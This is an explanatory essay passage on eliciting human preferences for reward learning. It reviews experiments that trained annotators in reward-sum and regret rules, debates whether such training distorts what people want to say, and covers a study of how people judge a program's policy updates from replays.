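Training people to follow the reward-sum rule changed their answers but made the learned reward worse, probably because few of the segment pairs included a trip that ended early. Even perfect training can't make up for information missing from the pairs. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons that included such trips, the program learned a good reward much more often.

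The new question had a clear effect only for reward sums. On a map where tunnels moved the van to a random place, the researchers also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They expected people to judge how much a segment had improved the van's prospects, including by luck, but the answers moved significantly towards the regret rule, which ignores luck. A developer should test a new wording on a task with a known reward before relying on it.

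The significance tests in the training and question experiments compared hundreds of answers, but each group had only nine or ten people, so a few unusual people could have affected the results. The researchers also replaced participants who failed a comprehension check. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from each of the untrained and reward-sum groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The regret lessons may have helped people understand the task, but the people who remained in each group may also have differed in ability or attention. The comparisons of learned rewards are even less certain, because the researchers judged them from graphs without a statistical test.

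### Why the regret training did not transfer

People trained on the van then judged a new task, in which a spaceship had to reach the Earth and the rewards were different. Those trained in reward sums applied their rule to the spaceship, but those trained in regret followed the regret rule no more often than untrained people did.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect mental fatigue. To calculate regret, participants had to work out the best possible route from the end of each segment, and they also had to learn a second task. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4 and the reward-sum group rated it at 1.2. The regret group also rated its skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Neither difference was significant when people were trained and tested on the same task.

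But a rating of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", and a simpler explanation is that the training had little room to improve on what people did naturally. Untrained people already matched the regret rule in 72.9% of their answers about the spaceship. In the delivery task, even people who had been shown the regret or trained to calculate it reached only about 75%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention this limited room for improvement, and suggest training people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it.

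If a developer's program can use the regret model, an ordinary question may therefore be enough. Training helps more when the program has to assume reward sums, provided the developer includes pairs in which one segment ends early.

### Does training distort what people want to say?

A person who wants the van to reach its destination may object to a rule that makes her choose the coins. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change what people want, only how they express it. On this view, by choosing the coins she reports only that this segment has earned more reward so far. A program that assumes her answers are based on summed reward will interpret them correctly, and can work out from many such answers that the van should go to the destination.

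On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), participants trained in regret rated their rule 6.3, while those trained in reward sums rated theirs 4.2. Many people in the reward-sum group were reporting something other than which segment they thought was better, though this doesn't mean their answers were false. If another developer used those answers in a program that assumed regret, the program would learn to overvalue coins. Developers should therefore keep the instructions and the exact question with the data.

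The experiments couldn't test whether training changes people's goals, because the researchers gave everyone the goal of making money with the van. Outside such a task, the distinction between a goal and its expression may be less clear. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often form a preference while answering, especially about unfamiliar or moral questions. It cites experiments in which people chose one option but rated the other higher, and in which describing the same outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" led to different choices. If someone has no settled view before the question, training may help create the view it was meant to help her express. Treiman and colleagues' finding that people kept the habits they had formed while training an AI is another reason for caution.

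The same evidence also counts against leaving the question vague. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, so people in an untrained group may be answering different questions. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The reply by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is therefore convincing for delivery routes, but much less so for judging whether a chatbot's political answer is fair.

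How much training is acceptable also depends on why the developer is asking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that people can have, which are extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, providing evidence, and having authority over what the system should do. Teaching a strict rule to people in the first role is ordinary job training, but people in the third role need to be able to reject the rule. To check whether training has distorted people's answers, a developer can ask them some of the same questions again in plain words and let them explain any answer that changed.

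### Checking whether the feedback helped

Good answers don't guarantee a better program, so the teacher should also compare the program's behaviour before and after each update. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied how well people do this. Their 280 participants taught a program that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, they watched the program and corrected its actions. The system then picked whichever ready-made policy best matched their corrections so far, and most participants could accept or reject it.

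One group got no demonstration, and the system adopted every update automatically. Only 65% of these updates improved the program's average score over 18 boards. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side. One group saw them on the board where they had given the feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the policies' scores differed most.

A replay on the same board helped people judge what had happened there, but it was a poor guide to the program's behaviour elsewhere. When an update had made the program worse on average, people who saw the same board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference. The researchers had told everyone that updates could do harm. People found the same-board replay more helpful for seeing how their feedback had changed the program, so their satisfaction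 was a poor measure of how well they could judge an update.

A replay can hide a mistake. Suppose the four-tile dog already goes right on every tile, and an update makes it turn left on tile 2. Starting from tile 4, the old and new versions both walk through the door and return to tile 4, so the trainer sees no difference. The trainer would see the mistake at once by starting both on tile 2.

A single striking contrast can also mislead. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 5 on the last. It is better overall, but a teacher who sees only the board with the largest difference sees a loss. The study also used a known score to find the board with the largest difference, and a teacher usually doesn't have such a score. Without one, the developer can run both versions in many situations and show the teacher some where they act differently, along with a few chosen at random.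 The situations where they differ help the teacher find mistakes, and the random ones give an idea of how common the mistakes are. If the program sometimes acts at random, the teacher needs to see several runs of each version. The developer should keep the old version until the teacher has accepted the new one.
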